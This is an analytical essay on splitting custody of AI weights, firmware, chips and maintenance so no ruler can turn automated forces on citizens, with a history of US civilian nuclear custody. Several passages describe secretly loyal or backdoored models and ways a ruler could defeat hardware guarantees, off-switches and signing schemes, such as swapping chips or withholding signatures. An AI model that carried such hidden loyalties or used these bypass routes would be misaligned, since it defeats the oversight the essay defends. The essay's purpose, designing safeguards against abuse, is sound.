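# Dividing Control of Model Weights, Firmware, Chips and Maintenance in Automated Armed Forces

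## The parts of an automated force and who could hold them

An automated force is a body of weapons, drones and robots that can do the work of soldiers or police without a human operating each one. No country has replaced its army with one, though armed forces are buying machines that need less and less human direction. Such a force depends on whoever supplies its AI models, software, chips and maintenance. Proposals to divide control would put separate institutions within the country in charge of these parts, so that a ruler who wanted to turn the force on the population would have to win over or overpower every one of them.

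The proposals address the possible loss of a check on unlawful orders. A leader who orders an unlawful attack today needs soldiers to carry it out, officials to administer it and a public that tolerates it, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's AI model Claude should behave, warns that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work those people used to do. Anthropic's approach is to have Claude itself refuse, as one of the "many hands" that a power grab needs. Dividing control of the parts would instead give the power to refuse to institutions that the machines cannot run without.

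The self-coup, in which a leader who already holds office seizes power unlawfully, matters most here. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson argued that an American president would get little help with one from the armed forces, because troops are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. Robots that fully replace soldiers would change this, because current law might allow the military to program them to follow only the commander in chief.

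Nobody knows how strong a check human soldiers are on unlawful orders. Researchers at UMass Amherst (2025) polled 818 active-duty American service members and found that 80% understood their duty to uphold the Constitution and humanitarian law even against orders. Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab that ran the poll, called whether they would actually disobey "a murkier question" in a column excerpted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. The duty is also politically disputed. When a group of senators and representatives reminded troops of it in a November 2025 video, the president accused them of sedition, according to *Refusing Unlawful Orders*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO. Nobody had to design this check into human armies, but someone would have to build it into an automated one.

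### One drone and its suppliers

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is a useful example because the Air Force has published a good deal about who supplies what. CCAs are drones that fly alongside crewed fighters and can strike, scout or jam with minimal direction from the pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that in June 2026 the Air Force ordered at least 150 by the end of the decade from the two firms, and that it eventually wants about 1,000. CCAs are only semi-autonomous and are poorly suited to crowd control, but a more capable machine would need the same kinds of parts.

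General Atomics builds the FQ-42A aircraft and has brought in Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, to help meet the Air Force's demand (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up*). Once the Air Force takes delivery, the government holds the airframe, but what the aircraft can do after that depends on its model weights, firmware, chips and maintenance.

A drone that runs on a trained AI model gets its judgement from the model weights, the numbers that make up the model. The AI developer usually holds the weights, but anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. In the CCA, the nearest equivalent is the mission autonomy software, which interprets commands and directs the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* reports that a version supplied by Collins Aerospace, part of the defence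 group RTX, controlled a prototype for more than four hours in February 2026. A human on the ground sent commands throughout.

The next layer down is the firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its hardware. A manufacturer can sign firmware with a secret key so that the device refuses any version the key-holder has not approved. The Air Force has not said publicly who holds such a key for the CCA. The manufacturer is the most likely holder, since the aircraft makers are responsible for integrating both the mission software and the separate flight software, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. If the Air Force keeps the key itself, no outside party holds this part.

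All of this runs on chips. Usually one company, such as Nvidia, designs them and another, such as Taiwan's TSMC, manufactures them. Either could in principle refuse to supply more, though it would be odd for a country to rely on a foreign manufacturer to protect its constitution.

Maintenance includes repairs, spare parts and software updates. Contractors do some of this work for the American military, and the services' own depots do the rest. The lack of an update can ground aircraft, as happened on a small scale with the CCA. In April 2026 one of the General Atomics prototypes crashed shortly after takeoff, and test flights of the type stopped for about six weeks, until a software fix was ready. A peacetime test programme could wait for the fix, but a ruler in the middle of a coup might fly the faulty aircraft anyway and accept some crashes.

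An automated force also needs fuel, munitions and radio links, but a state normally controls these already, so an outside party has much less power to withhold them.

### Separated parts and parallel suppliers

With separated parts, a different firm controls each part the force needs, so any one of them can stop the force by refusing. Using parallel suppliers, where several firms offer the same part, has nearly the opposite effect, because the force can keep going as long as one of them consents.

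Suppose each holder would refuse an unlawful demand with probability *p*, independently of the others. With *n* separated parts, one refusal is enough to stop the force, so the chance of stopping it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *n* parallel suppliers, all of them must refuse, so the chance is *p*^*n*. If *p* is one half, four holders of separated parts would stop the force 15 times out of 16, while six parallel suppliers would stop it once in 64.

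Real holders are not independent, because the same ruler threatens all of them under the same laws, and a firm that has seen others give in will probably give in too. If either all of them give in or all of them refuse, both formulas reduce to *p* and the number of holders makes no difference. Adding holders can also block more lawful missions by mistake. If each of four holders wrongly blocked 5% of lawful missions, independently of the others, the force would miss nearly one lawful mission in five.

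The CCA programme combines the two arrangements. Separate firms build the aircraft and write the mission software. But the Air Force has contracted a pool of six software vendors and can license from any of them over six years, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It also owns the technical standard that lets any vendor's software run on any compliant aircraft. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the programme's acquisition chief, said in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* that this proves the service is "not locked into a single solution or a single vendor".

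This makes sense for a buyer because it keeps prices down and upgrades quick. It also means that splitting a weapon among many companies need not give any of them a veto, which is the power to stop the force, or an unlawful use of it, by withholding a part. Whether a company has a veto depends on how easily the state can replace it. Parallel suppliers do guard against a different danger. If one of them has hidden a loyalty to its own executives in its software, only part of the force is compromised.

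The separation may also not last. Anduril builds the other CCA, the FQ-44A. In 2025 it lost the contest to write mission software for the first round of aircraft, a source told Breaking Defense (2025), but by June 2026 it was one of three firms with production options for that software. The Air Force plans to choose a primary provider by summer 2027. If it chooses Anduril, one company will supply both the FQ-44A and its mission software.

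Dividing the parts is also different from dividing command. A state could limit how many machines any one officer may direct. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends this rule for military AI, alongside buying from several providers. But each officer would still command a small working army, and small armies have overthrown governments. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, and in 1981 ten soldiers carried out the coup in Ghana. In his interview, Davidson suggested that a secretly loyal tenth of an automated force might be enough if the rest did nothing. The officers also answer to the head of state, who may be the person attempting the coup. Contractors and chip designers are outside that chain of command, and even a loyal tenth of the force needs what they supply.

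### What a refusal is worth

Four questions determine how much a holder's refusal is worth, whether the part is a spare engine or a signing key.

1. Can the force run without this part? A drone with no mission software might still fly by remote control, with human pilots, which at least brings back some people who could refuse.
2. Can the state compel the holder? It may have a court order, a procurement law or emergency powers at its disposal. It may also have soldiers to send to the building.
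3. Can the state replace the holder in time? A rival firm may have the same product ready, or the state may be able to make the part itself.
4. How soon does a refusal take effect? Stocks, spares and software that the state already has will carry the force for a while.

The last three amount to a comparison of times. Let *S* be how long the force can run on what it already has, *C* how long the state needs to compel the holder, and *R* how long it needs to replace the holder. The refusal stops the force from *S* until the earlier of *C* and *R*. If either is shorter than *S*, the refusal never stops the force. Suppose a contractor withholds spare parts when the air force has 60 days' worth in store. If a court can force delivery in 90 days and a new contractor needs 300, the refusal gives the country 30 days in which the air force cannot operate, starting 60 days after the refusal.

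A coup can be over in a day, so a veto that takes effect after two months does not stop the seizure itself. It may still make the new regime hard to sustain, particularly if the ruler has dismissed the soldiers and has only the machines. Davidson, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, describes a military coup as an effort to convince everyone in uniform that it has already succeeded, which is why plotters seize the radio station. A public refusal on the first day might undermine the impression that everyone supports the coup, though it would have no such effect on robots.

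### Parts that the state gets once and parts that it must renew

The answer to the fourth question depends largely on whether the holder gives up the part for good. Once the military has a copy of the model weights on its own computers, for example, the developer can withhold the next version but cannot take back this one. A repair is different because the aircraft will eventually need another one.

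| Part | What still works after a refusal | What the refusal stops |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Every copy the military already has | New versions and the developer's retraining |
| Signed firmware | The last version that the key-holder approved | Any change to that version |
| Chips | Chips already in the machines | New machines and replacement chips |
| Maintenance | Machines in good order, until they develop faults | Repairs, spare parts and fixes |

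Maintenance is the only part that runs out by itself. Refusing to provide any of the others leaves the force as it is, and whether that helps depends on what the force will already do. A key-holder has a real veto if the drones already have software that refuses to fire on civilians and the ruler needs the key-holder's signature to remove it. But if the drones left the factory ready to obey the ruler in everything, the key-holder has nothing left to withhold. Ageing software is not much of an obstacle either, since last year's model may lose to a foreign air force and still be good enough to use against a crowd.

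Designers can make the state keep renewing its access to a part that it would otherwise receive once. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the military send requests, but a combat drone that loses its link then loses access to the model, so armed forces have good reason to insist on a copy. A chip can require an operating licence, a signed permission that expires, and stop or slow down without one. The length of the licence determines how soon a refusal to renew takes effect. A ruler who can choose when to act will do so just after a renewal, so a 30-day licence should be counted as giving 30 days of use, not an average of 15. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that deliberate flaws in a licence mechanism might let its designers restrict other people's chips in unexpected ways.

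### Holders who are free to refuse

Dividing control works only if the holders are independent of the ruler. In a one-party state, the party that orders the attack may also choose the people who run the chip company. Where the state owns the whole arms industry, a minister may be able to quickly replace a director who refuses to help. In either case, all four holders could answer to the same person, which would leave control undivided. Davidson and colleagues aim their safeguards at democracies, though they think many of the principles apply more broadly.

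Democracies do not satisfy the condition automatically. A military depot belongs to the executive branch, so giving it the repairs leaves maintenance with the ruler. Private firms can also depend on the state. All six CCA software vendors, for example, are competing for licence fees from the same customer. The holders also need some independence from one another. Boeing lost its bid to build the CCA, but its subsidiary now helps General Atomics produce one. A few mergers among companies this closely connected could put several of the parts under one board.

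## Published proposals for dividing control of military AI

Davidson and colleagues want the AI industry to shift towards more firms that each do less. This is one of many recommendations in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which they wrote in April 2025 for Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They worry about military AI that openly obeys one leader, AI that someone has secretly trained to be loyal to them, and a handful of people having far better AI than everyone else. Only some of their recommendations would divide control of an automated force, and several of those mainly defend against secret loyalty, not against a ruler who gives orders openly.

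### The Forethought recommendations

Davidson and colleagues' advice to buy military AI from several providers has to apply both to the companies that make the military's systems and to the AI developers those companies use. If five drone makers all use the same company's AI to design their machines, that AI could plant the same hidden loyalty in all five designs. Even then, the providers are parallel suppliers, so none of them has much of a veto.

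Their idea of separate firms along the supply chain comes closer to putting the parts under separate control. They would encourage companies that specialise in adapting models for particular jobs or in selling access to them, and discourage AI developers from designing their own chips. They give the idea only half a sentence and a footnote, and don't explain how developers would be discouraged. It also goes against the trend, since OpenAI was already designing its own chips when they wrote.

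They recommend that an AI company separate duties. One team would write the document that sets out how the model should behave, and another would write the general code for turning such documents into training data. Other teams would produce the data for the particular model and train it. Someone on only one team would find it much harder to insert a secret loyalty than someone with access to every stage. Several people would review all the code. The company would also store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several safe places, so that anyone could check later whether the weights had changed.

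Davidson and colleagues accept that two people could still conspire to write and approve bad code. A bigger weakness is that all the teams have the same chief executive, and Davidson and colleagues worry about senior executives more than any other insiders. They do not propose giving the stages to separate institutions, which would be safer.

Instead of giving each officer a small group of machines, one proposal would let large groups of weapons act together, but only on orders that several high-ranking officials had approved. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Threshold keys could enforce the approvals.

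The court's role is the difficult part to design. If the machines must wait for a judge's signature, they cannot respond quickly to a missile attack. If they can act unless a judge objects, a ruler can bypass the court by keeping judges away from the system for an hour. Requiring the signature only for operations inside the country would avoid the worst of these problems. The officials are a weaker safeguard than the court, because in many countries the head of state can replace them.

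More tentatively, Davidson and colleagues suggest completely banning autonomous weapons from firing on citizens at home. The machines could fight abroad, or against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems at home, but only human soldiers could put down an insurrection. This would preserve the existing check as long as the country still had enough human soldiers.

Davidson and colleagues would also give autonomous weapons a human-controlled remote off-switch, hard-coded so that it works whatever the AI model has learned. An off-switch is the quickest veto available, because the force cannot keep operating on stocks of spare parts and old software after the switch is triggered. But Davidson and colleagues do not say who should hold it. A head of state who held the only switch could use it to disable units that refuse to join a coup. If an independent body held it, the state could try to jam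 the signal, and foreign hackers would have a strong incentive to attack the switch.

Their proposal for contracts comes closest to a holder's veto. They argue that contracts between AI companies and governments should give both sides real bargaining power, especially the power to veto particularly dangerous projects or deployments. They think this is relatively easy, and it needs no new technology, but it depends on a government that still honours its contracts or a court that can make it do so.

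Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. They give several reasons for adopting them anyway:

- A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of the decisions.
- If a safeguard costs little in productivity, a leader will struggle to justify removing it.
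- Many leaders might seize power only if the opportunity fell into their laps. One might never consider a coup until an unrestricted AI model points out that it is the best way to get what they want.
- Nobody knows today who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have reason to agree on limits now.

The point about opportunism is the most convincing, because it holds even if the safeguards are only a nuisance. The point about terms of service is weaker, since a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can look for another. Ignorance about who will be able to seize power is also temporary, because a president who has a loyal robot army will know the answer. Still, removing a safeguard takes time and attracts attention, which gives other people a chance to react.

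### Chips that enforce rules between rival states

Safeguards are harder to remove if engineers build them into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and outside systems. The guarantee processor can sign statements about how the AI chip has been used, for example that it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing. It can also block work that breaks a set of rules. Physical tamper protection is supposed to stop even a government from getting at either chip. The chip's owner, a group of states or someone in between could set the rules.

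An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), proposed that several parties jointly sign and regularly renew the rules. It optimistically promised compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, given enough research effort, and said that chip registries and human inspections would be unnecessary. In *Part III* of the later series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect both registries and inspections to be necessary, at least at first.

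Aarne and Petrie propose a system for rival states that distrust each other, and they write mostly about chips in data centres. In their basic scheme, a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, each hold a signing key. The chip accepts a new set of rules only if every approver has signed it, so any of them can veto a change. This makes it hard for one group to change the rules for its own purposes. It also slows changes, and the rules can never be stricter than the most relaxed approver will accept.

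The alternative is a vote, in which a change needs *k* votes out of *n*. A member can then block a change alone only if it has more than *n* − *k* votes. If a change needs five votes out of seven, for example, a member needs three votes to veto it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because otherwise the others could combine against them.

Every set of rules would also expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip that had not received a new set by then would lock. This would force everybody to keep up to date, but it would also let a single approver shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign new rules. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie propose letting a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules.

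This creates a new way to cheat, because an approver could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring more signatures for an extension would make this harder, and so would having chips prove which version they are running. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions, though they leave the details to future research.

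A fallback rule set would soften the effect of a deadlock. When the current rules expire, the chip would revert to stricter ones that still allow small computations, and perhaps particular jobs the authorities have already approved. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, but think it would be very hard to build into early versions.

The approvers still have to trust the guarantee processor. If they cannot agree on one design, two rival blocs could each build a processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs did not match. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the other had it too. Other countries could trust the device as long as they believed the two blocs were not colluding. The weak point is the mechanism that compares the outputs, because both blocs have to trust the enclosure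 around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

Lastly, inspectors would test a random sample of finished devices. If they test each device with probability *p*, the chance that they miss all of *n* compromised devices is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that they test at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one device in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of testing at least one chip from a batch of 1,000 bad ones is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. (Their footnote mislabels the formula as the chance of sampling none, but the 63% is right.) With 100 bad chips, the chance is only 10%. If the test detects a bad chip only half the time, the chance of detecting at least one of the 1,000 falls to 39%.

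Testing one chip in 1,000 may be enough to protect a large data centre, where a cheat might need thousands of chips, but a coup can need far fewer machines. Suppose each drone has one chip and a plotter wants 60 compromised drones, the number of troops who deposed the president of Dahomey. Inspectors would have to test about one chip in 20 to have a 95% chance of sampling at least one compromised chip.

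### When the rivals share a government

Aarne and Petrie leave domestic politics out of their analysis, except in one footnote. They write that if a country's military is largely AI-based, "whoever controls those AI systems will ...". For this reason, they think strong hardware guarantees may be extremely valuable domestically, to ensure a proper chain of command and keep the military under democratic, civilian control.

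The mechanism would need little change for domestic use. A legislative committee, a court, the defence ministry and the chip manufacturer could replace the four states as approvers, and competing domestic firms could supply the two processors. But these approvers would have much less power than the states to punish anyone who broke the rules.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to show why two rival states might keep an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each state, winning an AI race is worth *U*, and losing is worth nothing. Let *d* be the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and *w* the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first goes on to win if there is no catastrophe. Breaking it is then worth *U*(1 − *d*)*w*, so the agreement is stable if:

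*U*(1 − *d*)*w* < 1

If *U* is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, a state should keep the agreement unless *w* is above 74%. It probably will not be that high, because the other state will notice the breach and start racing too, which keeps *w* closer to one half.

A ruler attempting a coup at home is better placed to break an agreement than a state facing a rival. A coup may carry little risk of a catastrophe that ruins the ruler too, and if *d* is zero the threshold falls to 67%. More importantly, the holders have no army to race with. A chip company that discovers a breach can go to court, tell the newspapers or stop supplying chips, but it cannot respond in kind as a rival state would. Early detection therefore does much less to reduce the ruler's chance of winning. The model is crude, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, but it suggests that an agreement that holds between the United States and China might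 not restrain a ruler within the United States.

Some of the international safeguards also rely on people who would side with the ruler at home. Aarne and Petrie expect each country's intelligence agencies to look for cheating by the others, but a president's own agencies are unlikely to expose the president. They also want to give each customer a random selection of chips, so that nobody who has corrupted a batch can arrange to buy it. This achieves little if the army is the only customer.

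Expiry is also more dangerous at home. If the approvers deadlock and the chips lock, the country loses its army, and a foreign enemy would have good reason to encourage the deadlock. A domestic version would need the fallback rules from the start, however hard they are to build. One option is to combine them with the ban on firing at citizens, so that drones whose rules had expired could still defend the border but could not attack anyone inside it. The state might try to defeat this by feeding the drones a false location.

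The ruler could also abuse the right to withhold a signature. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could find a way around the rules on its own chips and then refuse to sign updates for anyone else's. A ruler could similarly bypass the rules for a few loyal units, then refuse to sign and let the rest of the army lock. This is a good reason to let the other approvers extend the current rules without the ruler's signature, while still requiring every signature to change them.

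Replacing a guarantee processor may be easier than breaking into it. Petrie and colleagues mention that these chips could be put in drones, but they call it "a very difficult problem" to ensure that nobody can swap them out in a conflict. A state that cheats on an arms treaty has to hide the swap from foreign inspectors, whereas a ruler at home could have the chips replaced in a few dozen machines at the army's own depots. An independent maintenance contractor would make this harder.

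### The chance of capturing every holder

A rough calculation shows how much it matters that the holders share a government. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose that the force needs four holders, and that a ruler has a 30% chance of capturing each one, by threatening its managers or replacing them. If the four outcomes are independent, the chance of capturing all four is 0.3^4, or 0.8%. Now add a 20% chance of a single event that captures all four at once, such as an emergency decree that puts them under military command. The total becomes:

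0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3^4 ≈ 0.206

That is about 21%, some 25 times the original figure, and almost all of it comes from the shared event. Changing the other numbers makes little difference:

| Arrangement | Chance that the ruler captures every holder |
|---|---|
| Four holders, no shared event | 0.8% |
| Four holders, 20% chance of a shared event | 20.6% |
| Five holders, 20% chance of a shared event | 20.2% |
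| Four holders who are each only 10% likely to give in, 20% chance of a shared event | 20.0% |
| Four holders, 10% chance of a shared event | 10.7% |

Adding a fifth holder reduces the risk by less than half a percentage point, while halving the chance of the shared event nearly halves the risk. Exposing the holders to different pressures therefore matters more than having many of them. No single decree should apply to them all, so one might answer to the legislature, another might answer to the courts, and a third might belong to a state or provincial government.

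If one holder gives in, the chance that the ruler has also captured the other three is about 47% with the shared event, compared with 2.7% if the holders were independent. The remaining holders would therefore be wise to treat the first capture as an emergency.

### Later proposals and the missing parts

More recent proposals mostly concern who approves and oversees the government's use of AI, rather than who has custody of the parts. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* lists approval by several parties, limits on how much autonomous force one person can command, and geofencing, which would confine weapons to set areas. It presents all three as work still to be done. In the United States, only a Defense Department directive currently governs autonomous weapons, and the government could rescind it at any time.

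Forethought also wants someone to write a plan for a government-led AI project that distributes power, with several groups on its governing board, outside audits, and guarantees that no single company ends up controlling everything. It wants this done now because governments will probably design such a project in a crisis, when they tend to use whatever plan already exists.

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that the executive branch should need Congress's approval to use advanced AI in areas that Congress considers especially open to abuse. These might include prosecutions and domestic military deployments. The president would have to propose a specific system, with its safeguards, its authorised users and the changes that officials could make to it later, and Congress would then vote on it as an ordinary law. The model is the Senate's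 power to confirm senior officials. O'Keefe argues that if an AI system can do the work of a whole department, its design matters at least as much as the choice of who runs the department.

Congress could make an approval expire, or void it if the executive broke the conditions, but neither would physically stop the drones from flying. The scheme's penalties would help the holders more. Companies that wilfully helped with an unapproved deployment would face civil and criminal liability, which would give a supplier that wanted to refuse a good excuse. O'Keefe concedes that a gridlocked Congress might approve too little and leave the government unable to do its job.

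Other proposals favor less division of control. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that models should be replaceable and under state control, because the state is legally accountable for military action and suppliers should not end up setting its limits.

None of these proposals gives control of model weights, firmware, chips and maintenance to four separate institutions. A complete design may exist elsewhere, but anyone working from these proposals would have to combine them and fill in the missing parts.

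| Part | What the proposals offer | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Several AI developers, with a contractual veto over dangerous deployments | Who keeps the copies that the military runs |
| Firmware | Several approvers, who must all sign any change | Which domestic institutions would be the approvers |
| Chips | Separate chip designers, and processors from rival makers | What stops the government from buying ordinary chips instead |
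| Maintenance | Nothing | Who does the repairs |

The 0.8% figure assumes that the ruler needs all four holders, which would not be true in a careless design. Suppose that the drones' rules forbid firing on citizens and that one agency alone signs the firmware. The ruler then needs only that agency to remove the ban, so on the same illustrative numbers the ruler's chance of success is 30%, even without a shared event. The other three holders can still withhold repairs and new chips, but the drones will already be on the streets by then.

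Requiring all four holders to sign the change would fix this. The ruler could still bypass the firmware by having the maintenance contractor install unrestricted chips from the chipmaker. That requires two holders' cooperation and has a 9% chance of success, or 27% with the shared event. Designers might prevent this by making a drone's weapons respond only to a chip that all four holders had approved, but that means solving the same swapping problem that Petrie and colleagues call very difficult.

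## Civilian custody of American nuclear weapons, 1947 to 1967

From 1947, the United States divided control of its nuclear weapons in much this way. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept the bombs while the armed forces kept the aircraft that would drop them, so neither could carry out a nuclear attack alone. The arrangement formally lasted until 1967 but was mostly over by 1959.

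The Army had run the bomb programme during the Second World War, and a bill before Congress would have left it in charge. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb objected, and Senator Brien McMahon supported them, according to the Arms Control Association. Congress passed McMahon's alternative, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a commission of five civilians to develop, make and keep atomic weapons. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) writes in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* that supporters of the act feared a military-run programme would start an unthinking arms race and preempt democracy.

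The Act also contained an exception that let the president order the Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense". Every later transfer relied on this power or its successor in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

### The capsule

A nuclear bomb needs a core of plutonium or uranium. In the bombs of the late 1940s and early 1950s, this core was a separate capsule that a crew inserted shortly before use. The rest of the bomb, including the casing, conventional explosives and electronics, was the non-nuclear assembly, which could not produce a nuclear explosion by itself. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, recalls that in 1952 and 1953 crews finished preparing an Army warhead by fastening the capsule in place and swapping a green SAFE plug for a red ARM plug.

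The capsule was close to an ideal part for a holder to keep, because the bomb was useless without it and nobody else in the country made one. The armed forces had no stock of their own, so a refusal to release capsules would have taken effect immediately. The weakness was that the president could sign an order compelling the holder to release them.

At first the division hardly mattered because the country had almost no nuclear weapons. In April 1947 the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, told President Truman that there were about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no competent team to assemble them. The news shocked Truman, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), an internal history by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). The government has since released the history with many of the numbers blacked out.

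Civilian custody also depended heavily on soldiers. Around 1950, the Commission had 11 employees at Site Baker, one of its permanent storage sites. The military had about 500 people there, including some 200 guards, and did the inspections and routine maintenance under the Commission's supervision. The 11 civilians could not have stopped the armed forces from taking the capsules, but an officer who took them would have been openly breaking the law and could not have passed it off as a routine movement of equipment.

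### How the military got the bombs

The armed forces began asking for custody almost at once. They argued that they needed instant access to the bombs in an emergency, and that crews could not rely on a weapon they had never handled or repaired. They also wanted a single chain of command from the president to the units that would fight. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for the military to look after. Lilienthal agreed, but Wellerstein notes that his journals suggest he also opposed the transfer because he thought the military was far too eager to use the bomb.

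The dispute peaked during the Berlin crisis of 1948. The Soviet Union blockaded the city on 24 June, and Truman sent B-29 bombers to England and West Germany, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States. On 21 July the secretary of defense, James Forrestal, urged Truman to transfer the stockpile to the military. Truman refused, and three days later publicly called custody of atomic weapons "the proper function of the civil authorities". The reasons he gave Forrestal included the general world situation and the close connection between custody and weapons research. He also suggested he might reconsider after the autumn elections.

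After Truman's refusal, the military continued preparing to take custody of the weapons. It trained more technicians and worked with the Commission on plans for a rapid transfer in an emergency. By 1950 its people were doing so much of the work at the storage sites that nobody could still argue they lacked the competence.

The first transfers were of non-nuclear assemblies only. On 14 June 1950, eleven days before the Korean War began, Truman gave the military 90 of them for training. After the war broke out, he let it store more in Britain, on Guam and aboard aircraft carriers. This was a reasonable compromise, since it put the bulky parts close to the front while the essential capsules stayed in the United States, ready to follow by fast aircraft.

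This arrangement lasted less than a year. In the spring of 1951 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked Truman for a few complete weapons. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal, somehow learned of the request and called the White House. Truman had already decided to approve the transfer when he saw Dean on 6 April. The weapons went to Guam in late June.

When the services asked in 1952 to store more components overseas, Truman replied that the numbers he had already authorised should be enough if the services had not overstated how quickly they could fly components out. But that September he accepted in principle that the Defense Department should hold all the weapons outside the continental United States, and as many inside it as military readiness required. The readiness standard seems to have set no clear limit on how many weapons the department could hold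 at home.

President Eisenhower applied the principle on a much larger scale. In June 1953 he approved sending out enough capsules to match the assemblies already on ships and at bases under full American control. In December 1954 he approved dispersing weapons to air bases in the United States. In August 1955 he made one exception, under which the Commission would keep custody of bombs of more than 600 kilotons (about 40 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb) even when they were at a military base or on a warship.

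This meant sending civilian custodians to live with the bombs and travel with the capsules. The defense secretary, Charles Wilson, complained that a civilian aboard a warship might reveal to an enemy what it was carrying. The Commission agreed in 1956 to let military officers act as its custodians on ships, and in 1957 Eisenhower extended this to every base that held the large bombs. Commanding officers now held the weapons on the Commission's behalf, so they were responsible for preventing their own unauthorized use of them.

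From 1956, all finished weapons in the Commission's custody would also pass automatically to the military if one of several senior commanders declared a defence emergency. A 1960 revision moved this power up to the Joint Chiefs, but neither version gave civilian custodians a right to object.

In February 1959 Eisenhower transferred every weapon at a military base or on a ship, whatever its size, to military custody. The Commission kept only part of the reserve, and by 1966 it no longer saw any point in keeping that. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed handing over the rest, which would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer on 10 February 1967.

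| Date | Weapons in the stockpile | Who held them |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | The Commission held all of them |
| January 1953 | About 1,000 | The Commission held all but a few dozen |
| 1959 | 12,305 | The military held about 82% |
| January 1961 | About 18,000 | The military held about 90% |
| 1966 | About 30,000 | The military held all but about 1,800 |
| 1967 | More than 31,000 | The military held all of them |

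In 1966 the Commission still had 1,800 weapons, more than the United States had owned in mid-1953. But the military already had about 28,000, so the Commission could not have prevented a nuclear war by withholding its own.

### Readiness, crisis and sealed pits

Sealed-pit weapons removed a physical basis for civilian custody, though they may not fully explain why it ended. The manufacturer builds the core permanently into such a weapon, so there is no capsule to store separately. The first sealed-pit warhead, the W25, went into production in January 1957. It also used a new kind of battery that could be stored indefinitely and start instantly, whereas crews had to charge the old ones and then use them within a month. According to Stevens, nobody could any longer clearly distinguish a peacetime weapon from a wartime one.

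However, sealed pits did not start the transfers to the military. Truman had released the first capsules almost six years earlier, and the plan that Eisenhower approved in December 1954 would have put more than a third of the nuclear components in military hands by July 1956, before the factories had finished any sealed-pit weapons. Sealed pits probably sped up the later transfers and made them harder to reverse.

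Sealed-pit weapons did not have to end civilian custody. When the United States supplied nuclear weapons for its allies' forces to use, an American custodian could keep the arming plug, without which a sealed-pit weapon would not detonate. The government did the same at home with the National Guard, whose members were not Defense Department employees and so could not have custody of warheads. As late as 1969, the Guard manned more than half of the active air defence units in the continental United States, and a separate detachment at each site controlled access to the plug. The Atomic Energy Commission's civilian custodians could have held the plugs in the same way. Wellerstein argues that the weapons could have been designed to preserve civilian custody if that had been the main concern, and that the designs changed partly because custody was already shifting.

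Crisis better explains the timing of the first transfers, but only partly. Truman had refused to transfer weapons during the Berlin blockade, which was also a serious crisis. Between then and the Korean War, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb and the American military learned to maintain the stockpile. But most of the weapons changed hands after the fighting in Korea stopped. *Guarding the guardians*, by the political scientist Peter Feaver, dates the change from "assertive" to "delegative" civilian control, in which civilians leave more of the decisions to the military, to 1953–58.

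This leaves readiness, which seems to me the wrong thing to dismiss as a pretext.

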